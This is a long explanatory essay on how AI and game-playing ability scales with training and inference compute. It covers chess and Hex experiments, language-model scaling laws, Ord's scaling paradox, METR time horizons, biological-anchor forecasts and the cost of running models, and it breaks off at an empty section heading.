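The Stockfish developers compare versions of their chess engine by how much extra time the weaker one needs to draw level. This measures the gap in computation, so it doesn't depend on the rating scale. In ten-second games, version 14 needed about six times as long as version 17. In one-minute games, they estimate it would need about 16 times as long, though this is an extrapolation, because version 14 was still losing with eight times as long.

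Thompson and colleagues instead compared chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Programs with ten times as much computing power were 242 points stronger on average, or about 73 points for each doubling. The Deep Blue team had assumed 200 points for a tenfold increase when it planned the machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. For Go, Thompson and colleagues found 246 points for a tenfold increase.

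One paper calculates that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess strength. That probably overstates its importance, because software improved over the same decades and the two effects are hard to separate. The same paper cites a study in which a modern chess program would have reached Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer, whereas Deep Blue needed a supercomputer.

The amount of computing machines need to match people also differs between games. By Thompson and colleagues' rough count, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol used about 7,500 times as much computing power as the chess computer Deep Blue.

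### Jones's experiments with Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Hex to study how a game's difficulty affects the computation it requires. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped grid, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. A bigger board makes the game harder without changing the rules. Chess is less convenient for this purpose because the standard game comes in only one size.

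He trained his players with AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns entirely by playing against itself. Before each move, a search explores continuations that the network suggests and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The network then learns from these moves, which improves later searches.

Jones trained about 200 networks on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He capped training compute at 10¹² FLOP on the smallest board and 10¹⁷ on the largest. He saved 2,800 copies of the networks at different stages of training and had them play each other in about 700 million games. To set the top of the rating scale, he had the best ones play MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of these sizes. All the training took about 500 graphics-card hours.

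For each board, he plotted the best rating that any network reached with a given amount of training compute. In every case, the rating stays flat at the level of random play, then rises by the same amount each time compute doubles, then levels off at perfect play.

In the range where playing strength rises with compute, ten times as much training compute adds about 500 Elo points. Jones says a player with twice as much compute therefore wins about two-thirds of the time, although 500 points per tenfold increase implies 70%. He compares this to a toy game in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to their compute, and the highest number wins. A player who draws two numbers against an opponent's one wins two-thirds of the time. Training in Hex may amount to sampling strategies and keeping the best, but Jones says the match may be a coincidence.

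Widening the board by one cell multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Going from 3×3 to 9×9 takes six such steps, which raises the compute about 118,000-fold, from roughly 10¹¹ to 10¹⁶ FLOP. This growth is exponential in the board's width, but far slower than the growth in the number of possible positions. Each cell can be black, white or empty, so the 72 extra cells multiply the number of arrangements by about 2 × 10³⁴. The compute needed to do better than random moves grows more slowly than the compute for perfect play, by a factor of four per step according to Jones's text and about two according to his fitted equations.

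These figures depend somewhat on how Jones calculated the ratings. He was worried about the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, so he also rated every network by its games against one top player. These ratings were noisier. They rose 600 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and each step up in board size took almost ten times as much compute, but the curves kept the same shape.

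Jones could also predict the curves for larger boards from the curves for smaller ones, and the predictions got better as he included more board sizes. He found no sudden jumps that would suggest a network had learned a key idea. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to extrapolate such curves, but he could check his predictions only on boards small enough for MoHex to play perfectly.

Jones then varied how many positions the search examined before each move, from 1 to 512, on the 9×9 board. With ten times as much training compute, a network could reach the same rating with about a fifteenth of the search. A network that examines 450 positions a move could therefore match its rating with only two if it were trained with a hundred times as much compute. Jones was surprised that search could substitute for training so easily, since search takes so much less compute. His explanation is that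 search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all positions.

The computation needed to play at a given level therefore varies, even with a fixed method, because developers can use more computation in training so that the player needs less during play. Developers of language models face a similar choice.

### Other games

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran a similar experiment with Connect Four and Pentago. Players try to complete a line in both games, but they have at most seven possible moves in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago. Playing strength still grew in proportion to training compute raised to the power 0.55 in both games, which is about 220 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute. As in Hex, the trend continued until the players were close to perfect.

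They don't know why Hex gives so much more, but they suggest the reason might be the game itself or that Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider. The table converts all these results to the same units. For the two engines, it uses the average of the four doublings.

| Game | Computation that varied | Elo per doubling | Odds grow as computation to the power | Increase in computation that doubles the odds |
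|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Stockfish 14 | Search | 28 | 0.23 | 20 times |
| Chess, Fruit 2.1 | Search | 118 | 0.98 | 2 times |
| Chess and Go, historical programs | Computing power used in play | 73 to 74 | 0.6 | 3.1 times |
| Connect Four and Pentago | Training | 66 | 0.55 | 3.5 times |
| Hex | Training | 150 | 1.25 | 1.7 times |

More training compute doesn't always produce a stronger player. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros trained networks on Checkers and on Oware, a game in which players capture seeds. Playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The networks hadn't reached perfect play, since Oware networks trained with different settings became stronger.

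The cause seems to be how these games end. Captures gradually empty the board, so many games finish in the same few positions, which become some of the most common in the training data. The largest Oware networks got better at evaluating these positions but worse at evaluating openings, where accuracy matters much more. The evidence for this explanation is weaker in Checkers. In Oware, removing late positions from the training data didn't solve the problem. A curve of playing strength against computation fitted to smaller networks would not have predicted any of this.

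The same work offers a partial explanation for why returns diminish. In Connect Four and Pentago, a few positions occur very often and most are rare, and the networks evaluate the common ones most accurately. If a larger network mainly improves on rarer positions, each improvement affects fewer games. Neumann and Gros say they still lack a full theory connecting this pattern to Elo.

### Felten's argument from chess

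In the Princeton CITP post that compared exponential growth with a savings account, the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to argue against an intelligence explosion. From the 1980s to 2018, the Elo ratings of chess programs rose almost linearly, while hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially. Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, and exponential growth in a machine's intelligence brought only linear growth in its ability to design other machines.

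In his model, intelligence increases at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, so intelligence at time T grows roughly as T log T. This is because the slope of T log T is log T plus 1, while the logarithm of T log T is log T plus a much smaller term, and the two are nearly equal when T is large. Using natural logarithms, T log T is about 460 when T is 100 and about 6,900 when T is 1,000. Ten times as much time brings only 15 times as much intelligence, barely faster than linear growth.

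Felten doesn't claim to know that machine design works this way, but he finds it very plausible and thinks people who expect an explosion have the burden of showing otherwise.

Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) responds to readers who objected that linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. It accepts that the two scales make identical predictions, but treats Elo as the natural one, partly because the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide. That is a good reason to rank chess players by Elo, but it gives no reason to think that a machine's output as a designer grows like its Elo rating rather than like its odds of winning.

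The choice changes the forecast. If design ability grew like the odds in the 50-point example, the rate of improvement would be proportional to intelligence to the power 0.415, and intelligence would grow as about T to the power 1.7. With the exponent of 1.25 from Hex, the formula would give infinite intelligence in a finite time. Neither result is a serious forecast, but Felten's T log T is no better supported. He acknowledged in *Singularity Skepticism 4* that putting numbers on intelligence is "fraught with complexity".

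Felten points out that chess also has a ceiling. A player who makes one mistake every two games will score at least 25% against a perfect opponent, and so can't be more than about 200 rating points below perfect play. He cites research by Ken Regan that puts perfect play at around 3600. The best programs were already near 3500, so in January 2018 Felten predicted that progress would flatten within a few years.

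Stockfish is still improving, but more slowly than before. According to Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish gained about 49 points a year between February 2018 and July 2021 at the slowest of the three speeds listed, and about 22 a year from then until January 2026. The developers say that the next version, Stockfish 19, is up to 44 points stronger in their own tests.

A slowdown near perfect play comes from the rules of chess and would happen no matter how productive extra intelligence was in other fields. Physics may also limit machine design, but there is no sign that current designs are close to that limit.

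Designing machines also differs from playing chess in ways that could make it harder. One of Felten's readers noted that chess and Go involve no chance, the players can see the whole position, and it is obvious who has won. A program can therefore use computing power to play millions of practice games that cost little to run. Someone designing an AI has to run slow, expensive experiments, and the results are often hard to interpret.

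Felten's graph shows how well chess programs play, but his argument is about the designer's skill, which is better measured by how much computation the design improvements save. Stockfish 17 came out about three years after Stockfish 14 and plays as well as it in fast games with a sixth of the time. If the developers kept up that pace, the savings would multiply even while the Elo ratings flattened. But they also use a great deal of donated computer time to test their changes, so their ingenuity alone doesn't explain the sixfold saving.

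## Language models: ability against training compute

Language models are used for far more kinds of task than chess programs are, so they are a better guide to how general ability grows with computation. Most of those tasks don't end in a win or a loss, so researchers began with a narrower measure, how well a model predicts text. They found that it improves in a very regular way as training compute increases, and they call the curves fitted to this trend scaling laws.

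### Predicting the next word

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that token. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 5% gives a loss of 3.0. A model with an average loss of 3 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

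Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, then measured the loss on 660 million tokens held back from training. The smallest model had 768 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the largest had 1.5 billion. The loss depended mainly on the number of parameters, the amount of text and the compute, and hardly at all on the model's shape. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

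Loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters (with an exponent of 0.076), the amount of text (0.095), and compute (0.050). The compute exponent applies when the developer divides compute well between a larger model and more text. Doubling the compute then cuts the loss by 3.4%, since 2 to the power −0.05 is about 0.966. Halving the loss takes 20 doublings, or about a million times as much compute.

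That is a very high power, but not an exponential. If accuracy means one divided by loss, every doubling of accuracy on Kaplan's curve takes a million times as much compute. On an exponential curve, each doubling would take a larger multiple than the last.

### The floor under the loss

Kaplan's formula can't hold forever, because it implies that loss will approach zero, and nobody can predict every word of a text they haven't read. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to level off, and guessed that this might happen near a loss of 1.7 and at about 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten.

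Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues added a minimum loss to the formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. The best size was in the middle of the range, because small models lacked capacity and very large ones used up the budget before they could be trained on enough text.

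Their formula for loss is E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The other two terms shrink as the model and the text grow. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or about 6 × N × D FLOP in total.

Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers with ten times as much compute train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recommendation by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. They used the same amount of compute as had been used for Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters that was trained on much less text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher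 on a wide range of tests.

But their fitted numbers contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, recovered 240 data points from the colours in a published chart and found that the original fitting software had stopped too early (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024). Their corrected fit raises the floor from 1.69 to 1.82. It gives a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches Chinchilla itself, while the original formula gave about 70. The table applies the corrected formula to models whose compute is divided in the best way.

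| Training compute | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 2.31 | 0.49 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 2.03 | 0.21 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.91 | 0.09 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.86 | 0.04 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute removes 56% of the loss above the floor. The first increase lowers the total loss by 12%, the second by 6% and the third by 3%. The last two rows are far beyond the training runs used to fit the formula, and they depend heavily on the floor. The original and corrected floors differ by 0.12, which is more than all the loss above the floor at 10²⁵ FLOP.

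The compute needed to halve the loss depends on whether the loss is measured from the floor or from zero. The part above the floor is proportional to compute to the power −0.178, so halving it takes about 49 times as much compute. Under this formula, a total loss of 3 can't be halved, because 1.5 is below the floor. The factor of a million comes from Kaplan's choice to measure from zero.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) explains most of the disagreement between the two studies. Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up much of a small model, and most of their models were small. Pearce and Song generated artificial results from Hoffmann's formula, analysed them as Kaplan had, and reached nearly the same recommendation for model size. The same choices, together with the missing floor, account for the different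 curves of loss against compute.

Hoffmann's formula has since needed another correction, because it adds the effects of model size and text separately. This implies that extra text helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this isn't true and added one exponent that links the two effects. The average error fell from 5.2% to 0.7% when they predicted the loss of three runs about ten times larger than any they had fitted. In the table, an error of 5% is nearly as large as the gain from 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP. On a second collection of runs, the new exponent barely changed the error at long range.

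Researchers also have no accepted explanation of why loss follows a power law, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as describing only the measured range, which seems the safest way to read it.

Developers no longer follow the Chinchilla ratio. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) notes that Meta reportedly trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the recommended amount. By the corrected formula, a model of about 190 billion parameters could have reached the same loss with about 60% of the training compute, but it would have taken 2.7 times as much compute to run. The calculation is rough, since Llama's text and vocabulary differ from Chinchilla's, but it shows that a developer can use more compute in training so that the model needs less to run.

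### The scaling paradox

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord finds these returns both very impressive and very poor. He starts with a chart that OpenAI published with o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The chart shows that o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition for strong high-school students rises linearly with the logarithm of the compute used in training, and also with the logarithm of the compute used in answering. In each case, equal gains in accuracy took the same multiple of compute.

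These are logarithmic returns, which Ord says are usually a sign of a brute-force method, like trying every combination of a lock. He sees a similar pattern in the GPT series. GPT-3 was clearly better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 than GPT-3, but each step took about 70 times as much training compute.

He then applies Kaplan's power laws, defining accuracy as one divided by loss. The compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the amount of text as the 11th and the number of parameters as the 13th. He accepts that this growth is polynomial, which computer scientists usually consider manageable, but the powers they encounter in practice are rarely above 3. Better algorithms cut the compute needed by about a factor of three each year, but he thinks they don't make the curve less steep, because they cut compute at every level of quality.

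Ord thinks Hoffmann's results make things worse, because the curve of loss against compute flattens, so loss falls even more slowly than a power law would predict. A floor under the loss would produce this flattening. If accuracy is measured from that floor, the compute needed grows as about the 5.6th power of accuracy, which is still steep but much less so than the 20th power.

The o1 chart is weaker evidence than it looks, because its scores are percentages and can't rise above 100. Test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of compute, and the middle of that curve looks straight. The chart would therefore look much the same whether mathematical ability, by some other measure, was growing slowly or quickly.

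Ord doesn't conclude that scaling was a mistake, because AI companies had room to spend thousands of times more than anyone had spent on a model, and the possible rewards, such as automating much of human labour, were enormous. Financial returns might also rise much faster than the technical scores. He adds that the human mind learns without an internet's worth of text, so a far more efficient method must be possible, and someone who found it could apply it at once to all the hardware the industry has built.

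### Small gains in loss, large gains in ability

Five years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had raised the main objection to judging models by loss. If someone added a string of random tokens to every text, the loss would rise by a fixed amount that no model could remove. Every improvement would then be a smaller percentage of the loss, though the models would be as good as before. Ordinary text already contains a lot of this unpredictability.

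Averaging can also hide improvements that a reader would notice immediately. If one token in a thousand is the answer to a hard problem, and a better model raises the probability of the right answer from 1% to 90%, the loss on that token falls by 4.5. The average loss falls by only 0.0045, or about 0.2% of a loss of 2.

The corrected formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher, a difference of 1.3%. But on MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions in many subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. Loss is therefore a poor measure of ability, though it is excellent for predicting how a training run will go. The 20th power describes how hard it is to reduce loss, which people don't directly care about.

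### Intelligence as the logarithm of compute

Some people accept the logarithmic returns and build them into the definition of intelligence. They start from the S-shaped curves. Scores on a typical test rise from below 10% to above 90% as effective compute grows about tenfold. The rise is a logistic curve, the symmetrical S that statisticians use for probabilities, when plotted against the logarithm of compute, but it would be lopsided if plotted against compute itself.

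Psychologists use the same curve for IQ tests. The chance that someone answers a given question correctly is roughly a logistic function of their IQ, and it rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 points. If we match the two curves, each tenfold increase in effective training compute adds about 50 IQ points, with a plausible range of 25 to 100. A machine with an IQ of 1,000 would then need about 10¹⁸ times as much effective compute as one with an IQ of 100, and about 10⁹ times as much text. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, IQ would rise by about 50 points every year.

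The conversion between IQ points and effective compute is unreliable. A test contains easy and hard questions, so its curve should be wider than the curve for a single question. Designers also choose the difficulty of their tests, usually so that models neither fail everything nor pass everything at once, and this partly determines the width of the curves. Under this conversion, two people 90 IQ points apart would differ 63-fold in effective compute. Human brains vary far less than that in size and energy use, so most of the difference would have to come from wiring and learning. An IQ of 1,000 also has no agreed meaning, because IQ ranks people against one another.

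A logistic curve can also be described as a power law in the odds of success, rather than as logarithmic returns. Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% raises the odds from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase. If that takes ten times as much compute, the odds grow as compute to the power 1.9, which is faster than in any of the board games. Choosing between IQ and odds as the measure of ability is the same as choosing between Elo ratings and the odds of winning.

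For many purposes the odds are more useful. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will almost certainly solve it within 500 independent attempts, if someone can recognise the right answer. A model that gets each step of a job right 90% of the time will complete ten steps without error 35% of the time, and raising its success rate to 99% per step increases that to 90%. A modest gain on each step can therefore make much longer tasks possible.

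### The Epoch index and METR's time horizons

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used logistic curves to put many tests on one scale. They gave each model a capability and each test a difficulty, so that a model scores 50% when the two are equal. They also gave each test a slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. They fitted these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Because some models took more than one test, the scale can be used to compare models that never took the same one.

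The Epoch Capabilities Index is a rescaled version of this measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 (March 2023) a score of 125.8 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's page on that model. Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, and later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024.

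METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a scale that is easier to interpret. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, many of them in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this 50% time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026, METR lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%, and several later estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

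METR's tasks can't reliably measure the newest models. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", but it considers its measurements above that length unreliable. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* cautions that the tasks are also well defined and easy to score, and it isn't clear what a horizon of a month would mean. It might mean being able to do something like a new employee's first project.

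The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that a model's score on their capability index predicts the logarithm of its time horizon, explaining 85% of the variation. Equal steps up the index therefore multiply the horizon by equal factors, so largely the same models show steady progress on the index and exponential progress in time horizon.

### Why dividing the trends gives the wrong answer

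Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Dividing each ability trend by the compute trend would suggest that the index gains about 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute. It would also suggest that the time horizon grows as compute to the power 0.8 if the horizon doubles every 196 days, or 1.8 if it doubles every 89 days.

But as training compute grew, developers also found better algorithms, chose better data, trained models to reason, and let them use more computation on each answer. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4.5's capability at 2.09 and GPT-5's at 2.65, a gap about as large as a typical year of progress. Judging the effect of compute from these two models, without accounting for the other improvements, would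 suggest that more compute makes models worse.

Ho and colleagues separated the factors by comparing models within a family. Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 each came in several sizes trained with the same recipe, so differences in capability within a family should come mainly from compute. On average, capability rose by 0.39 for each tenfold increase in compute (0.168 for each increase by a factor of e).

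The best models gained 0.55 a year. At the LLaMA rate, fivefold yearly growth in compute accounts for about 0.27 of that. Ho and colleagues attribute about 0.3 a year to better algorithms, enough to cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold every year. Dividing the capability trend by the compute trend therefore overstates the return to compute roughly twofold, because it credits compute with the gains from algorithms. On the Epoch index, a tenfold increase in compute alone would add about 9 points, rather than the 20 that this division gives. Reaching GPT-5's capability with 2023 methods would have taken about 500 times GPT-4's training compute.

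Combining the LLaMA rate with the link between capability and time horizon gives an estimate that the horizon grows as training compute to the power 0.62. Doubling the length of task that a model can complete would take about three times as much compute, and making it ten times as long would take about 41 times as much. The compute required therefore grows as a power law rather than an exponential, and it rises far more slowly than on Kaplan's curve.

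It is also a rough estimate. The rates for the three families ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, so doubling the horizon could take 2.6 to 4.8 times as much compute. The uncertainty about algorithms is even wider, with the yearly saving in compute ranging from nothing to fiftyfold depending on the family. The calculation also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, but some may help only large models. The models with the longest horizons are reasoning models, unlike the LLaMA families.

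Progress seems to have sped up around April 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models. Ho and colleagues found that its pace nearly doubled, from 0.35 a year to 0.69. Their method isn't very reliable, since it also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, but METR's time horizons began growing faster at about the same time. If reasoning caused the change, training compute doesn't explain this part of the trend either.

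### What would happen if compute grew more slowly

Growth in training compute may slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that bigger investments take longer to arrange. A company can rent $30 million worth of chips immediately, but a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build, and a new chip factory costing about $300 billion takes four to five. Ord also expects appreciable slowing from 2027.

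How much this would slow AI depends on whether researchers need more compute to keep finding better algorithms. If they could find them at the same rate with a fixed stock of chips, progress would continue at about half speed. But researchers need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. Since compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the two growth rates must be proportional.

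The table compares the two assumptions, starting from a doubling time of four months. The middle column uses Ho and colleagues' central estimates.

| Growth in training compute | Doubling time if algorithms improve regardless | Doubling time if they depend on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2.2 times a year | 5 months | 8 months |
| None | 8 months | No growth |

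Compute has grown and algorithms have improved together for most of the past decade, so it is hard to tell from the record which column is closer. Whitfill and colleagues' assumption also rules out a runaway in which AI keeps improving its own software without more chips, so their result can't be evidence against one.

### Forecasting from the brain

Before there were scaling laws for language models, some forecasters used the brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train a human-level system. *On AI and Compute*, an essay from March 2019, predicted that within five years a training run would pass a milestone proposed by the researcher Ryan Carey, the computation a human brain does in its first 18 years. If the brain runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, that is about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The prediction was right, as GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Ord's figures. But GPT-4's time horizon was three and a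 half minutes, so this much compute didn't give it the abilities of a young adult.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy turned this kind of comparison into a detailed forecast known as biological anchors. According to Epoch AI, she first estimated how much compute 2020 methods would need to train an AI that could transform the economy, then how quickly better algorithms, cheaper chips and larger budgets would make that training feasible.

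Cotra derived several possible answers from the brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, near Carlsmith's central estimate, then a person does about 10²⁴ FLOP in their first 30 years. That would be enough if machines learned as efficiently as children. At the other extreme, repeating all the computation done by nervous systems during evolution would take about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Other anchors lay in between, including some that assumed an artificial network would need about as much compute to run as a brain and used scaling laws to estimate the compute needed to train it. The anchors span a factor of 10¹⁷, so the date depended heavily on Cotra's judgment of how much weight to give each one.

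Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that her premises were impressively accurate but her date was about twenty years too late. A large part of the reason is probably that algorithms improved faster than she assumed. She expected them to halve the compute needed every two to three years, which reduces it by a factor of about five over six years. The threefold yearly saving that Ord quotes would reduce it by a factor of about 700 in that time, and Ho and colleagues' sixfold saving by about 47,000.

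People still disagree about whether the method is worth defending. One contributor to the debate around *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that Cotra's mistake doesn't undermine it, because the recent gains from reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, are shallower than they look. The contributor says these gains came quickly because developers had used almost no reinforcement learning before, and that it is at least a thousand times less efficient than ordinary training on text. If so, progress could slow towards the pace that compute alone would predict. The verdict of "twenty years too late" also compares Cotra's date with other people's current forecasts, which run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, rather than with the arrival of the system she was trying to predict.

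## The cost of running a model at a given level of ability

The computation a model uses on a task is the computation per token, times the number of tokens per attempt, times the number of attempts. Developers charge for this computation, so we can study several years of prices. Prices are only a rough guide to FLOP, but for a few models the FLOP can be calculated directly.

### The computation one instance needs

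For each token, a model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter it uses, or about 2 FLOP per parameter. Chinchilla uses all of its 70 billion parameters on every token, so each token takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a small part of the network. Comparing each token with the text before it takes additional computation, which grows with the length of the text.

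Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, as an example. The model uses at most about 45 billion of those parameters for each token. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips, which can do 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at low precision, can read 8,000 tokens in about a millisecond. That allows about 9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, compared with the 2 × 10¹² it would take to use every parameter.

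Suppose a user sends 8,000 tokens and gets back 1,000, at 35 tokens a second. The request takes about 1.5 milliseconds of the rack's time, or 10¹⁵ FLOP, spread over 29 seconds. One instance of the model therefore runs on about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Real racks don't reach their peak speed. Epoch AI estimated, after calibrating against 111 test runs, that one rack produces 400,000 tokens a second, enough for about 11,000 such users. On that estimate, each user needs about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s of peak capacity.

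That is about a sixteenth of the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough to match a human brain. Kimi K2.6 writes roughly ten times as fast as people talk, so it uses little computation by this standard even if its answers need a lot of hidden reasoning. But it can't do everything a brain does, and the missing abilities might account for the difference. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the best closed models are. If one of them took ten times as much computation per token, an instance would still need less than Carlsmith's figure.

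The figure is this low only because thousands of users share the rack. To write each token, the chips have to fetch the model's weights from memory, all 500 gigabytes of them in Epoch AI's calculation, and they can use each fetch for many users at once. With a single user, moving data would take almost 900 milliseconds per request and arithmetic only 1.5, so the processors would be idle more than 99% of the time. Running a million copies of a model therefore takes far less than a million times the hardware that one copy needs. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents based on frontier models at the same time. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.)

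Models cost much more to run on long inputs. All of the world's newest Nvidia chips together could generate about 20 billion tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each had 128,000. This affects agents most, because they reprocess their earlier work at every step. In the coding tasks of *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), about 90% of the tokens at the lowest thinking effort were text the model had already processed. New output made up under 4% of the tokens but 54% of the bill.

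### Paying for more ability at one date

Ben Cottier described two opposite trends in his talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. Reasoning models do better the more people spend on running them, while any given level of performance quickly gets cheaper. Spending more on a model moves it along the cost curve, while falling costs shift the curve itself. The two trends are easy to confuse because they happen at once.

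The simplest way to get more ability from a model is to let it think for longer. On OpenAI's chart for o1, using a hundred times as much inference compute raises the model's score in competition mathematics from about 20% to about 80%. The odds of a right answer rise sixteenfold, from 1:4 to 4:1, so they grow as inference compute to the power 0.6. The exponent is the same for historical chess programs, though this may be a coincidence.

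A hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised o1's score only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that it takes about 10,000 times as much of this training to match 100 times as much inference. Training compared far better in Hex, where ten times as much training replaced a fifteenfold increase in search. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also finds that inference often looks like the better use of compute, but questions the figure of 10,000, because it comes from a few points on a chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis, and better training methods have probably steepened the curve since. When all training compute is counted, the exchange can be about even. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* describes a test on long documents in which models with a tenth of the training compute needed ten times as many tokens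 to reach the same score.

Another way to spend more is to make many attempts and keep one that works. If an attempt costs $1 and succeeds 20% of the time, a success costs $5 on average. A model that costs $3 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time is cheaper, at $3.33 per success. Repeated attempts also give a simple explanation for logarithmic returns. Suppose a model's success rate on a test's problems ranges from 100% down to one in a million, with the problems spread evenly over those six factors of ten. Each tenfold increase in attempts then lets the model solve roughly another sixth of the problems, so the score rises steadily with the logarithm of the cost even though the model is unchanged. Extra attempts don't help with problems the model can never solve.

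Giving a model a more structured description of a task can sometimes be a cheaper way to improve its results than having it think more. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, a model working from the original bug report fixed one software bug 47% of the time at low thinking effort and 99% at high effort. With more structured descriptions of the same bug, it succeeded 99.6% of the time overall. The other four tasks left much less room for improvement, and on most of them the model almost always succeeded at any effort level.

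People can also pay for a better model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combines test scores with archived prices to find how much it cost to run each model on a whole test. The tests were GPQA Diamond (very hard multiple-choice science questions), a practice version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (real bugs in software). The table converts the paper's results for the models that offered the best value at the time into odds of success. The conversion assumes that the paper's price logarithm is base 10, which the paper doesn't state, because only base 10 reproduces its published price declines.

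| Test | Tenfold spending multiplies the odds by | Spending that doubles the odds |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.8 | 16 times |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 9 times |
| Practice AIME | 4.5 | 2.9 times |
| o1 thinking for longer, AIME | 4.0 | 3.2 times |

The last two rows agree well, though one compares different models and the other compares a single model at different settings. The SWE-bench row is based on 13 data points and is very uncertain. The steepness of the cost curve differs greatly between science questions and competition mathematics, so more ability does not have a single price, even at one date.

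### What an hour of an agent's work costs

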